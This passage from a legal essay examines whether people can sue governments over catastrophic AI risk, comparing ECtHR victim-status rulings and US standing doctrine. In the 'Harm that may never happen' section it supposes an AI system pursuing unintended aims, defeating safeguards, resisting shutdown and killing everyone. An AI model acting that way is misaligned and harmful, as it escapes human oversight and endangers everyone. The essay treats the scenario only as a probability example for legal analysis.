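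Judges also have reason to be cautious about claims brought before a disaster. A disaster helps to show which precaution was missing. Before one happens, a court would have to choose between competing predictions and then decide how much safety is worth paying for, which the Court says is mainly a job for governments. For example, if an overly generous prison leave policy caused one extra killing a year in a city of 1.5 million people, each resident's annual risk would be 1 in 1.5 million. Letting any resident challenge the policy in advance would give the courts control of prison policy based on a tiny personal risk.

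That objection works against risks that are small for each of many people, but not against a danger that would kill everyone at once. The court did not require Öneryıldız to show that his house was in more danger than his neighbour's, and it would be odd to require this when millions of people are in danger.

Evidence is a more serious obstacle. In Istanbul, experts had identified the gas, the nearby homes and the missing equipment. In Tyrnauz, records of mudslides went back to 1937. People who complain about an unprecedented danger have no such history, so they need another way to show that the threat is real and that a particular measure would reduce it. They will also find it harder to prove a breach if the government has done something, however inadequate, because Russia lost after doing nothing.

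## Victim status at the European Court of Human Rights

A government can breach its duty to regulate a danger even if some of the people in danger cannot take it to court. Under Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights, people, groups and non-governmental organisations may complain to the European Court of Human Rights only if they claim to be victims of a breach of the Convention, a requirement lawyers call victim status. This excludes the actio popularis, a claim that someone brings in the public interest without being personally affected. In the Swiss climate case, the Court repeated that people may not challenge a law simply because they think it breaches the Convention. But it also warned against applying the requirement mechanically, because too formal a reading would make the protection of rights illusory.

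### Direct, indirect and potential victims

A direct victim is someone whom the breach personally affects, even if the state never meant to harm them. The survivors of the mudslides in Tyrnauz, for example, could complain to the Court.

An indirect victim is affected by what happens to someone else. Indirect victims are usually close relatives of a person who has died, such as the father of the driver shot dead near Milan by a prisoner on leave. This category does not help with extinction, because no relatives would survive to bring a claim.

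The European Court of Human Rights also recognises potential victims. It may accept people who claim that a law already affects them, even if no official has applied it to them, provided they belong to a class of people whom the law risks affecting directly or must change their behaviour or risk prosecution. The rule is much stricter for people who fear a future breach. In theory the Court examines a breach only after it has occurred, and it departs from this only in highly exceptional circumstances. The applicant must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence of the likelihood" that a breach will affect them personally. Suspicion and conjecture are not enough.

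This rule depends on when the breach happens, which can be long before the harm, as it was at the rubbish tip in Istanbul. A resident who fears an AI catastrophe should therefore argue that the state is exposing them to danger today. A claim that predicted a future breach would probably fail, since few people would call a 1% chance a likelihood.

That argument works only if being exposed to a risk counts as being affected, as it sometimes does in environmental cases. The Court has accepted that a serious enough risk can bring a complaint within Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life and the home. It considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts and how closely it is connected with the applicant, which can depend on how near they live to the source. These criteria suit complaints about a nearby factory but are much harder to apply to a danger that is not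 tied to a particular place.

### When everyone is exposed

The European Court of Human Rights normally asks whether a government's conduct directly affects the applicant or creates a real risk of doing so. In the Swiss climate case, this test was difficult to apply because climate change may affect everybody in this way, so a huge number of people could claim to be victims.

The judges worried that if they accepted too many people as victims, anyone could use the courts to change general policy, which would disturb the separation of powers between judges and elected governments. But they also saw that accepting too few could let a government with obvious failings harm people's rights without anyone being able to complain. They added that the people who stand to suffer most from climate change are poorly represented in today's decisions, because much of the burden falls on later generations.

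The Court could have used the rule about general laws and treated everyone as a member of a class at risk. It refused because this class "could cover virtually anybody" and so would not limit who could complain. It did not deny that everyone was at risk, and it said that everyone could claim a legitimate personal interest in seeing the risks disappear. The Court therefore demanded more than exposure in order to protect the division of work between courts and governments, and its reasoning does not support the idea that a danger is smaller when many people share it.

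The same two worries arise with AI, but they carry different weight. The case for leaving the danger to voters is stronger, because a sudden catastrophe would kill them too, whereas many of them will die before the worst effects of climate change. But leaving an obvious failure without a legal remedy is also more serious when nobody could correct it afterwards.

### The two tests for individuals

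To limit the number of victims, the European Court of Human Rights set two tests for people who complain that a state is doing too little about climate change:

- The applicant must face a high intensity of exposure, which means that the harm or the risk of harm to them is significant.
- There must be a pressing need to protect the applicant individually, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

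The threshold for victim status is "especially high". The Court considers the applicant's vulnerability, how probable the harm is and how soon it could occur, and whether the risk is local or general. It kept its usual rules for people who have already suffered a specific loss, such as someone whose home has flooded.

The Court accepted the four Swiss women's evidence that recent summers had been among the hottest on record in Switzerland, that heatwaves were killing people, and that older women were particularly at risk. But belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough to give them victim status. Three of the women supplied medical records and described the precautions they had to take in hot weather. The Court accepted that heat had reduced their quality of life, but found that none had a critical condition that public measures or reasonable personal precautions could not relieve. The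 fourth had a certificate showing that she had asthma, but she had also said that she had never seen a doctor about heatwaves, so the Court could not connect her illness with her complaint.

This reasoning depends on the women being able to cope. People can close the shutters or go somewhere cooler during a heatwave, but nobody can take a similar precaution against human extinction. The resident therefore has a stronger case than the four women on the second test. On the first test, the harm could hardly be more severe, but the resident would still have to establish how probable it is.

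The Court said that it needed "distinguishing criteria", and it designed the tests to separate people who suffer unusually badly from everyone else. When a danger would kill everybody, no such group exists. If judges follow the wording of the tests, which is about how badly the applicant is exposed, everyone might pass. But nobody passes if judges follow the tests' purpose, and the Court's concern about the actio popularis makes this outcome more likely.

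### Laws on secret surveillance

In secret surveillance cases, the Court has accepted that almost anybody can be a victim. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978) and *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it let people complain without proving that anyone had spied on them. The Russian law allowed the authorities to intercept any mobile phone user's calls, and people had no effective way to challenge this in Russia. The Court therefore accepted that the law's existence could make any user a victim.

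That class is about as wide as the one the Court rejected in the Swiss case, so its size cannot be the whole explanation. Secrecy is a better explanation, because people under surveillance cannot prove it when the state hides the evidence, whereas someone made ill by heat knows about it and can ask a doctor for a certificate. Surveillance laws can also affect people immediately, since those who think the state may be listening will speak less freely.

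The two kinds of complaint also differ in what judges must do. A court can check whether a surveillance law contains adequate safeguards, such as independent approval before the police tap a phone. The European Court of Human Rights pointed out that solving the climate crisis takes a complex set of laws, taxes, and public and private investment. Judges have reason to be more careful about allowing a case that could require them to rule on such measures.

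Claims about AI fall somewhere between claims about secret surveillance and claims about climate change. AI developers have information about their systems that the public cannot see, so a claimant may be unable to prove how dangerous a system is. People whose phones may be tapped have a different problem, which is that they cannot find out whether they are affected. If an AI system could kill everyone, everyone knows that they are at risk. A court could therefore deal with a developer's secrecy by insisting on the public's right to information, without changing the rules about who may complain. The comparison with surveillance is more useful for the remedy, because asking a state to license and supervise a small number of AI developers is closer to asking for safeguards on phone tapping than to asking it to rebuild its energy system.

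### Why the association succeeded

An association cannot die in a heatwave. For this reason the European Court of Human Rights does not accept associations as victims of a breach of the right to life, or of harm to health. But it distinguishes being a victim from representing victims, and in the Swiss case it let an association do the latter. To represent people in a climate case, an association must meet three conditions:

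- It is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there.
- Under its own statutes, it pursues the dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in the country.
- It is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people whose lives, health or wellbeing climate change specifically threatens.

The Court also considers whether the association is non-profit, how transparently it operates, and whether hearing it would serve the proper administration of justice. The Swiss association had more than 2,000 members, all women, with an average age of 73. The Court counted in the association's favour that the Swiss courts had not heard the four individual women.

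The judges justified this rule on the grounds that climate cases are complicated and expensive, and that their outcome affects many people who are not in court. They also said that climate change is a "common concern of humankind", that its effects may be irreversible, and that associations can speak for people who have little influence on decisions. The Court also drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental organisations wide access to courts and that nearly every Council of Europe country has ratified.

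As a result, 2,000 women who might all have failed separately could succeed together, even though their complaints were no stronger. This again suggests that the Court objected to the number of possible applicants, not to the weakness of their complaints. An association brings a single case, and the judges can check who runs it and whom it represents.

Most of these reasons also apply to human extinction. It would concern all of humankind, it would be irreversible, and a case about it would be too complex for most individuals to bring alone. The reasons based on the Aarhus Convention, which is about the environment, and on the state of the evidence apply less easily. The Court could take the dangers of climate change as established because the Swiss government did not dispute that there was a climate emergency, whereas a government might well dispute the danger from AI.

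### Nearly three million residents

The following January, the Court decided a case about a danger that was local but threatened many people. For decades, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste around Naples and Caserta in southern Italy, in an area known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or "Land of Fires". Between 2013 and 2015, Italian ministries listed 90 affected municipalities with about 2.9 million residents, slightly more than half the population of the Campania region.

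In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights described Italy's very slow response to the dumping of hazardous waste. A parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. The next year, an informer from one of the criminal organisations told parliament that the waste was being buried systematically, but the state kept this testimony secret until 2013. By then, the US Navy had told its personnel in the area to take precautions. Researchers had found raised cancer rates there, although they could not show that the waste had caused any particular person's illness.

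Italy argued that the applicants had to prove that the waste had made them ill. The Court disagreed and unanimously found a breach of the right to life. It was enough that the applicants had lived for a considerable time in listed municipalities, where the pollution had been going on for decades and people could not avoid it.

The Court also took a precautionary approach, holding that scientific uncertainty about the effects on a particular applicant did not remove Italy's duty, because investigating the risk was one of the most important parts of that duty. Otherwise a state could escape its duty by failing to study the danger. By the same reasoning, a government that never examined dangerous AI systems could not defend itself by saying there was little evidence. But in the Italian case, nobody disputed that the hazardous waste existed and was dangerous, and only its effect on each person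 was uncertain. Someone complaining about AI would first have to present credible evidence of the danger itself.

The residence test was easy to apply but produced some harsh results. The Court rejected nine applicants because they or their dead relatives had not lived in a listed municipality. Some of these applicants said that listed municipalities surrounded their towns. A committee of the Italian senate had acknowledged that the list rested on presumptions and that places outside it might also be polluted. The Court replied that the authorities were better placed to draw the boundary and that it did not have enough evidence to include these towns. It therefore held gaps in the evidence against the state inside the boundary, but against the applicants outside it. It is awkward to let a government's list determine who can complain about that government, especially when part of the complaint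 is that it failed to find out which areas were affected.

The Court heard the case even though about 4,700 applicants were waiting in 36 similar cases. It used a pilot judgment, in which it takes one case, identifies the underlying problem and tells the state how to solve it for everyone. It gave Italy two years to introduce measures including a comprehensive strategy, independent monitoring and a public information platform. Meanwhile, it postponed similar cases that it had not yet sent to the Italian government. This weakens the argument that judges must deny people victim status to avoid being overwhelmed, but it does not address the separate objection that judges should leave general policy to governments.

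### Associations in Italy and Switzerland

Five associations had also complained about the waste, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaints by six votes to one. The majority said that the associations' founders and members, who lived in the affected municipalities, could have applied themselves, as other residents had. It also said that the rule in the Swiss case was limited to climate change.

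Judge Frédéric Krenc voted with the majority but wrote that the distinction caused him "a certain bewilderment". Large-scale pollution also crosses boundaries, and later generations may suffer from it and have to pay to clean it up. He found it hard to see why an association should be the ideal body to bring a case about climate change, but not one about pollution that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

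Krenc also had practical objections. An association lets people share costs and expertise, and can spare the Court thousands of nearly identical applications. He argued that if a country's own courts have decided that an association is well placed to protect people's rights, the Court should hesitate to disagree. He accepted that the actio popularis must remain forbidden, but wanted the Court to state its exceptions as general rules instead of allowing them case by case. Judge Georgios Serghides, who voted to let the associations in, called the distinction technical and not substantive.

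Krenc also gave the best defence of the two rulings, which is that they are consistent because each leaves somebody able to complain. The Court made it easier for associations to bring climate cases because it had made it harder for individuals, and turning both away would have left an "extremely harmful gap" in protection. In the Italian case, individuals could complain themselves, so there was less need for the associations to do so.

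A second defence is that the Italian applicants lived in a definite area, whereas climate change affects everyone. This distinction is real, but it is a weak reason to treat the Italians as individually affected. The area has 2.9 million inhabitants, more than some European countries, and the Court did not require any of the successful applicants to show that they were in more danger than their neighbours.

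Claims about catastrophic AI risk could fall into the gap that Krenc described. The Court might apply the Swiss case's strict tests for individuals, because an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone. It might also turn associations away, as it did in the Italian case, because the claim would have nothing to do with the climate. Nobody could then bring the claim. Anyone who defends the two rulings on the ground that somebody could always complain should reject this result.

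The simplest solution would be to let associations bring such claims, since the Court could still control who appeared before it. The Italian ruling leaves a little room for this. After deciding that the climate rule did not apply, the judges asked whether any other "special considerations" justified hearing the associations, and found none. In Italy the victims could apply for themselves, but if the Court held that nobody threatened by an AI catastrophe could do so, an association would have a much better argument.

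### Climate rulings since the Swiss case

The Court decided five more climate cases in 2025. According to Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR’s Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026), the Court had still not found that any individual met the two tests.

The most important of the five, *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, concerned ten licences that Norway granted in 2016 to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Six young people and two organisations complained. Three of the six were Sámi, an Indigenous people whose way of life depends on a stable climate. The Court accepted that climate change threatens this way of life, but not that the three Sámi applicants' hardship was of "high intensity". Most of the six also said that climate change had harmed their mental health or influenced their life choices. They had no medical certificates, and the Court found no serious effect beyond what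 any young person in Norway who knew about climate change might experience.

This last point compares the applicants with other people, much as the judge in Hawaii compared Tamlyn Hunt with his neighbours. The comparison makes some sense for anxiety, which varies from person to person and which a doctor can assess, but less for a risk of death that everyone shares equally, since a doctor could not certify that one healthy person is unusually vulnerable to extinction.

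The Court did hear the complaints of the two organisations, Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth. FTB Chambers' *Environmental Impact Assessments and Procedural Human Rights* reports that the Court saw them as a collective means of defending people's rights against the threats of climate change. But they lost, because the judges unanimously found no breach.

Still, the ruling helps people who complain before a disaster. According to the Court's own summary, *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025), a state must carry out a timely and comprehensive environmental assessment, in good faith and using the best available science, before it authorises a potentially dangerous activity. By the time of the ruling, the oil companies had given up all ten licences, and Norway argued that the licences would therefore cause no emissions. The European Court of Human Rights held that this did not defeat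 the complaint, because the right to information about a risk does not depend on whether the risk later materialises. A claim that a government has failed to assess a danger can therefore succeed while there is still time to prevent the harm. But such a claim secures only an assessment, and a government could carry one out properly and then let the dangerous activity go ahead.

Two young Italians brought cases against Italy and more than 30 other states. One described severe anxiety after a storm and supplied three medical certificates, but the judges found that these did not link the anxiety to the complaint. The other complained of allergies, breathing problems and nightmares after a flood. Columbia Law School notes that the Court also refused to consider the complaints against any state except Italy, because a country's emissions do not bring people who live elsewhere under its jurisdiction.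 By the same reasoning, someone living in Italy could not complain that France regulates AI too loosely, even though a system that escaped control in France might kill them too.

A group of Germans failed to qualify as victims partly because they could take "reasonable measures of personal adaptation". One critic objects that this reasoning shifts the burden of dealing with climate change from the state to individuals.

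In November 2025 the Court rejected a complaint by three individuals and an environmental association who wanted Austria to ban the sale of fossil fuels. Strasbourg Observers (2026) points out that the applicants filed their case before the Swiss ruling, so they could not tailor their arguments to its tests. One applicant, a farmer, said drought threatened her property. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, the Court said she would not have qualified as a victim even if the right to property covered such a claim.

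Commentators read this decision slightly differently. The ECHR Blog (2025) concludes that individuals now need medical evidence of how severely climate change affects them, as well as evidence that emissions create general risks. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) argues that the Court demanded no more than it had before. The second reading is more accurate, since missing or inadequate medical evidence had already counted against the fourth Swiss woman. But repeated refusals have made it clear that general evidence can achieve little without medical evidence.

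The Austrian decision also limits what applicants can ask for. The judges held that Article 8 does not give people a right to a particular measure of their choice, and that governments have wide freedom to decide how to reach their climate goals. Someone who asked the Court to order a ban on developing advanced AI would probably meet the same objection. A safer complaint would be that the state had no effective system for controlling the danger, leaving the choice of system to the government.

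Another Austrian, Mex Müllner, may become the first individual to pass the tests. He has a form of multiple sclerosis that worsens in heat. Bluewin's *Wie die Klimaseniorinnen*, a Swiss news report from July 2026, says he can hardly leave his flat once the temperature reaches 25°C and is almost completely paralysed above 30°C. His case was still awaiting judgment then. Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) describes it as possibly the next major test of the Court's approach to individuals.

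Müllner's illness distinguishes him from the general public, but what he wants would benefit everyone. He told the news agency AFP that he was not asking Austria to install air conditioning in his home, but wanted a solution that keeps the world habitable. If he wins, one unusually vulnerable person will have made a state do more to protect its whole population. Some people will always be more vulnerable to climate change than others and can try to bring such a case, but if a catastrophe would kill everyone, there may be no unusually vulnerable person to bring one.

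## Injury and standing in United States federal courts

Many leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Anyone who wants the United States government to restrain them would normally start in a federal court, because people who live outside the country cannot sue it in Strasbourg. Article III of the US Constitution lets federal judges decide only "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has derived the rules on standing from those two words. An association that sues for its members must show that at least one of them could have sued alone, which Strasbourg's climate rule for associations does not require.

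### The three-part test

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior so that nothing they fund or carry out wipes out a protected species. In 1986 the government decided that this requirement did not apply to projects abroad. A conservation group, Defenders of Wildlife, sued, and two of its members described how such projects could harm them. Joyce Kelly had travelled to Egypt to see the habitat of the Nile crocodile, and objected to American involvement in work on the Aswan High Dam. Amy Skilbred had visited the site of an American-funded project in Sri Lanka, where she hoped one day to see elephants and leopards. When asked when she would return, she said that the country was in a civil war and that she would not go back the next year.

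The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), and Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion set out the requirements of injury, causation and redress. The injury must be concrete and particularized, and actual or imminent. It must not result from the independent choices of someone outside the case, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to prevent or repair it.

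The women's plans to return "some day" did not make their injury imminent. Four justices also thought a ruling might achieve nothing, since the American agency was paying less than 10% of the cost of the Sri Lankan project, which could have gone ahead without the money.

The Act also allowed "any person" to sue over a breach. The Court held that Congress cannot give this right to people who have suffered no concrete injury, because doing so would transfer to judges the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out. A similar provision in a future AI safety statute therefore could not let every citizen sue. In *What's Standing After Lujan* (1992), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein disputed that the Constitution limits Congress in this way.

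A footnote in Scalia's opinion is more useful to the resident. People with a legal right to a procedure that protects their concrete interests do not have to meet the usual standards of immediacy and redress. Someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam, unlike someone at the other end of the country, can insist on an environmental impact statement, even if the dam is many years from completion and the statement might not change the decision. If a statute required an agency to assess dangerous AI systems before their release, everyone could argue that they have a concrete interest at stake, as the dam's neighbor does.

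### Leaving shared dangers to voters

Scalia had defended strict standing rules nine years earlier, as an appeals court judge. In *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element of the Separation of Powers*, he argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority (Scalia, 1983). When an agency wrongly fails to regulate someone else, he reasoned, the harm usually falls on the majority, which can vote. He thought a plaintiff who minds the harm more than other people do should try to persuade them rather than sue. He saw workers in a factory where officials have waived the safety rules as different, because they are in more danger than the rest of the public and may be unable to outvote it.

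Scalia argued that judges are well suited to protecting a minority but badly suited to deciding what is good for everyone. Because they come from a highly educated elite and answer to no voters, he thought they were likely to enforce the preferences of their own class. He also thought it healthy that agencies sometimes leave laws unenforced, just as many places stopped enforcing bans on Sunday trading long before repealing them.

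He applied the argument even to government wrongdoing that affects "all who breathe". He saw no reason to think politicians would neglect such a problem, and suggested that even Congress could not let people sue over it. An AI catastrophe would be the extreme case of a harm shared by everyone.

But a majority with an interest in safety may still not get it. A handful of companies can gain billions from a project and spend heavily on lobbying, while each voter has one vote and little reason to study the subject. Scalia's argument is also strongest when the majority can notice that it was wrong and vote again. In the Sunday trading example, people who later miss a quiet Sunday can revive the law, but they could not vote again after extinction.

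### Harm that everyone shares

The judge who dismissed Tamlyn Hunt's suit against OpenAI objected that the harms Hunt feared were speculative and that his neighbours shared them. These objections are easily confused but separate, since a harm can be certain and affect everyone, like a new tax, or be uncertain and affect only one person, like a threat from a jealous colleague.

Federal courts refuse to hear what they call generalized grievances. Scalia listed several in *Lujan*. One plaintiff wanted the government to publish the CIA's spending, another challenged a justice's appointment to the Supreme Court, and a group objected to members of Congress serving in the military reserves. Every other citizen had the same grounds for complaint, but the complaints were also abstract, because nobody was poorer, sicker or less free in any obvious way.

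In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a concrete injury can support standing even if it is widely shared. A group of voters wanted the commission to treat a pro-Israel lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have forced the organisation to disclose its donors and spending. Any voter in the country could have made the same complaint, but the Court let the group sue because lacking information that would help them vote was a concrete injury. As another example of a concrete injury that many people share, the Court gave a mass tort, in which one product or accident injures thousands of people.

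Scalia dissented, but even under his view the resident could argue that death is a particularized injury. He wrote that victims of a mass tort can sue because each suffers a separate harm. If two of them have burnt arms, they are different arms. Likewise, if an AI system kills two people, each death is a separate harm. Scalia objected to losses that people suffer only in common, such as not knowing who funds a lobbying group. This distinction is hard to reconcile with his 1983 remark about all who breathe, since harm to one person's lungs is separate from harm to another's.

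That remark referred to a 1973 case in which law students in Washington challenged higher railway freight rates. They argued that the rates would discourage recycling, leading to dirtier air and more litter in the parks they used. The Supreme Court let them sue, reasoning that if widely shared injuries did not count, nobody could challenge the most widespread and harmful government actions. Later courts have treated the students' chain of causes as about as weak as a court can accept, but that criticism concerns the evidence rather than the number of people affected.

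The Supreme Court considered a global harm in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts argued that the Environmental Protection Agency should regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and that rising seas were already taking the state's coastal land. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the state had standing and that sharing the risk with others did not reduce its interest in the outcome. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that a phenomenon harmful to humanity at large could not be a particularized injury to anyone. The majority's view is more convincing, since the state owned the land it was losing. But the majority also said that states deserve "special solicitude" in such cases, so individuals cannot rely on the ruling to the same extent, and suits by state attorneys general start with an advantage.

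Justice Anthony Kennedy had stated the general rule in *Lujan*, where he wrote that "it does not matter how many persons have been injured" as long as the plaintiff is one of them. By that standard, it would have been enough to ask whether Hunt would be harmed at all, rather than how he would fare differently from his neighbours.

### Harm that may never happen

The second objection is more serious for the resident. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups whose work involved talking to people the US government was likely to be watching challenged a law that allowed it to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they lacked standing, because the interception they feared was not "certainly impending". Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, the existence of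 the law might have been enough to make them victims.

The majority listed what would have to happen before the plaintiffs were injured. The government would have to target their contacts and choose this law over the others it could use. A special court would have to approve the surveillance, and the interception would have to succeed and capture a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad and meet their contacts in person, but the Court said that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

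The Supreme Court admitted in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of future injury instead of requiring certainty. A year later it presented the two as alternatives, so a plaintiff may show either. It has never said how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

A claim about AI is easy to break into a similar chain. A developer must build a sufficiently capable system, the system must pursue an aim nobody intended, the safeguards must fail, people must be unable to shut it down, and it must kill everyone as a result. If each of these five steps has a 40% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. That 1% already accounts for the uncertainty at each step, though a judge who sees five uncertain steps may still call the result speculative. If the evidence for the 1% is good, the claim is as solid as one about a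 dam that engineers give a 1% chance of bursting. But if the 40% figures are guesses, so is the 1%, and the judge is right to hesitate. Federal judges found only speculative fear in a Hawaii suit by two men who thought a particle collider might destroy the Earth.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether being exposed to a risk is itself an injury. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other suspects. It had sent reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. The other 6,332 had faced only the risk that it would send reports about them too. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they could not claim damages for that risk. It compared their position to that of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and, having arrived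 safely, has no reason to sue.

A federal court would therefore give the sleeper in the roulette case no remedy. McCarthy would say that the Court had confused escaping harm with not being wronged. But the ruling is less of an obstacle to a claim about extinction than it seems, because the only remedy worth seeking there is an order to prevent the harm, and the Court said that someone exposed to a risk may still seek one if the risk is imminent and substantial enough.

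### How small a risk can count

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. once gave opposite answers within six months on whether a particular risk was large enough for standing. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. A treaty banned it from 2005 but allowed exemptions for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had exempted too much of the pesticide. Its expert expected the 2005 exemptions to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer and 700 cataracts.

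In March 2006 Judge Raymond Randolph's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* spread these harms over 293 million Americans and the 145 years that the expert's model covered:

- Deaths: 10/(293 million × 145) = 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year.
- Non-fatal skin cancers: 2,000/(293 million × 145) = 1 in 21 million per person per year.

The court called the risk trivial and dismissed the case. It also rejected the view of some other appeals courts that any increase in risk counts as an injury. Doubling a risk of 1 in 100 billion still leaves almost no risk. The opinion quoted a judge's warning in a New York case that if such remote harms counted, any citizen could sue NASA for not doing enough about meteorites.

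But it misstated the skin cancer risk by describing 1 in 21 million as a person's chance over the whole 145 years, when it is the chance in a single year. Over the whole period, the chance is about 1 in 146,500 (2,000 cases among 293 million people).

The court agreed to reconsider. The agency's own expert now explained that it made more sense to express the risk over a lifetime, and put it at 1 in 129,000. An industry expert put it at 1 in 200,000. In August 2006 Randolph accepted that either figure was enough. The NRDC had about 490,000 members, so the number who would get skin cancer because of the exemptions was:

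- On the industry's figure: 490,000/200,000 = about 2.5.
- On the agency's figure: 490,000/129,000 = about 3.8.

The judges concluded that two to four NRDC members would get cancer, and that the group therefore had standing. They declined to say whether this way of counting was right. The group lost the case because the international decisions it relied on were not law that an American court could enforce.

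The same exposure therefore looked trivial when measured per year but serious when measured over a lifetime. This matters to a claimant who fears an AI catastrophe, because a 1% risk spread evenly over 50 years is only about 1 in 5,000 a year. Even that yearly risk is more than 25 times the lifetime risk that was enough to give the NRDC standing, and the harm is death rather than a treatable cancer.

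The judges' last step is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. If the cancers were independent of one another, there was a better than 90% chance that at least one NRDC member would get one. Suppose instead that the same 490,000 people face a 1% chance of all dying together. The expected number of deaths is 4,900, far more than four, but there is a 99% chance that no member is harmed. Their case is much stronger than the NRDC's if a court considers the risk to each member, but much weaker if it considers the chance that anyone will be harmed. Contractualists disagree over the same choice when they compare complaints ex ante and ex post. An association needs one member who could sue alone, and this rule favours looking at the risk to each member, because a person who sues alone can only point to their own risk.

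### Members nobody could name

Three years later the Supreme Court rejected a different use of statistics. The Forest Service had stopped inviting public comments and appeals on small projects, including sales of burnt timber from 250 acres or less. Environmental groups challenged the change after one such sale, on 238 acres of the Sequoia National Forest in California. One of their members had visited that site and planned to return, but the groups settled the dispute over that sale and continued to challenge the rules in general.

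In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that environmental groups challenging Forest Service rules lacked standing because they could not name one member whom a particular project would harm. Their remaining claim to standing rested on Jim Bensman, a member who had visited 70 national forests and planned to visit more. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that Bensman might come across land affected by the rules, but that this was hardly likely, since the national forests cover more than 190 million acres, an area larger than Texas.

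Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought it practically certain that some project would spoil some member's visit. The Forest Service intended to carry out thousands of these projects, and one of the groups, the Sierra Club, had more than 700,000 members, thousands of whom used the Sequoia forest alone. Breyer compared this to knowing that snow will fall in New England this winter without being able to name each town where it will land. He would have asked only whether there was a "realistic threat" of harm. The legal scholar Bradford Mank, who wrote about the case again in Mank (2011), also preferred that test.

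Breyer was right about the probability, but the majority also had a practical concern. Judges must confirm that a plaintiff has standing even when nobody disputes it, and they cannot easily check an organisation's claims about what its unnamed members do in their spare time. Groups that large should also have found it easy to find one member with a definite plan.

This ruling is not a major obstacle to a claim about extinction. The majority said that an association need not name the affected members when a practice affects all of them, and gave the example of a 1958 case in which Alabama tried to make a civil rights organisation hand over its membership list. A danger to everyone alive affects every member of every association, so an association would not have to identify which members are at risk, as it would if the harm were limited to one area of forest.

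### What a court could order

Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in 2015, claiming that it had promoted fossil fuels for decades while knowing that they were changing the climate. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that some of them had concrete injuries, even though everyone suffers from climate change. One had left her home because of a water shortage, and floods had repeatedly driven another out of his. The court also accepted that there was enough evidence of causation to hold a trial.

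Juliana v. United States failed on redress, by two votes to one. The plaintiffs wanted the court to order the government to draw up a plan for phasing out fossil fuel emissions, and then supervise the plan itself. The majority thought this would require many policy decisions that belong to Congress and the president. Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government to one that sees an asteroid heading for Earth and shuts down the only defences. She argued that the Constitution does not allow the deliberate destruction of the nation. Her asteroid and the meteorites in the NRDC case are opposite extremes in the argument about injury. But the majority could accept that the harm was coming and still hold that it had no power to order a remedy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025.

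Younger plaintiffs have since tried narrower claims. Eighteen children challenged the way federal agencies discount future costs and benefits when they write rules on greenhouse gases. At a rate of 3% a year, preventing $100 of damage 50 years from now is worth about $23 today. The children argued that this discriminated against them in favour of adults. The Ninth Circuit rejected their case in April 2026 (*G.B. v. USEPA*, 2026). According to Climate Case Chart's *Genesis B. v. EPA*, the children had not shown that the policy was meant to discriminate against them. The judges also found the link between discounting and particular harms too speculative, since agencies weigh many other factors when they regulate.

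Another group of 22 children and young adults challenged three orders in which President Donald Trump told agencies to promote fossil fuels. As Climate Case Chart's *Lighthiser v. Trump* explains, the district judge in Montana found that the orders would add meaningfully to carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but thought that *Juliana* ruled out a remedy. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), decided in June, the appeals judges agreed about the remedy but also held that the plaintiffs could not show that the orders were responsible, because agencies might have approved the same mines and pipelines under other laws. The appeals judges did not decide whether the plaintiffs were injured.

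The judges were also alarmed by the plaintiffs' request for an order to stop agencies from carrying out the president's policy. A court would have had to examine hundreds of decisions for signs of the banned orders, and the district judge had predicted that hearings would continue for the rest of everyone's lives. Declaring the orders unlawful would not have helped either, because a declaration does not by itself reduce anyone's exposure to heat or smoke. The Ninth Circuit said that people should normally challenge agency decisions one at a time.

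*Ninth Circuit Dismisses Constitutional Climate Case*, a statement by Public Justice, a legal group that supports the plaintiffs, objects that the harm keeps growing while children bring one case after another. A better objection is that if 500 decisions each cause a five-hundredth of the damage, a judge can find every one of them too small to matter. Risk thresholds have the same problem. Still, the judges had good reason to doubt that one court could supervise a country's energy policy.

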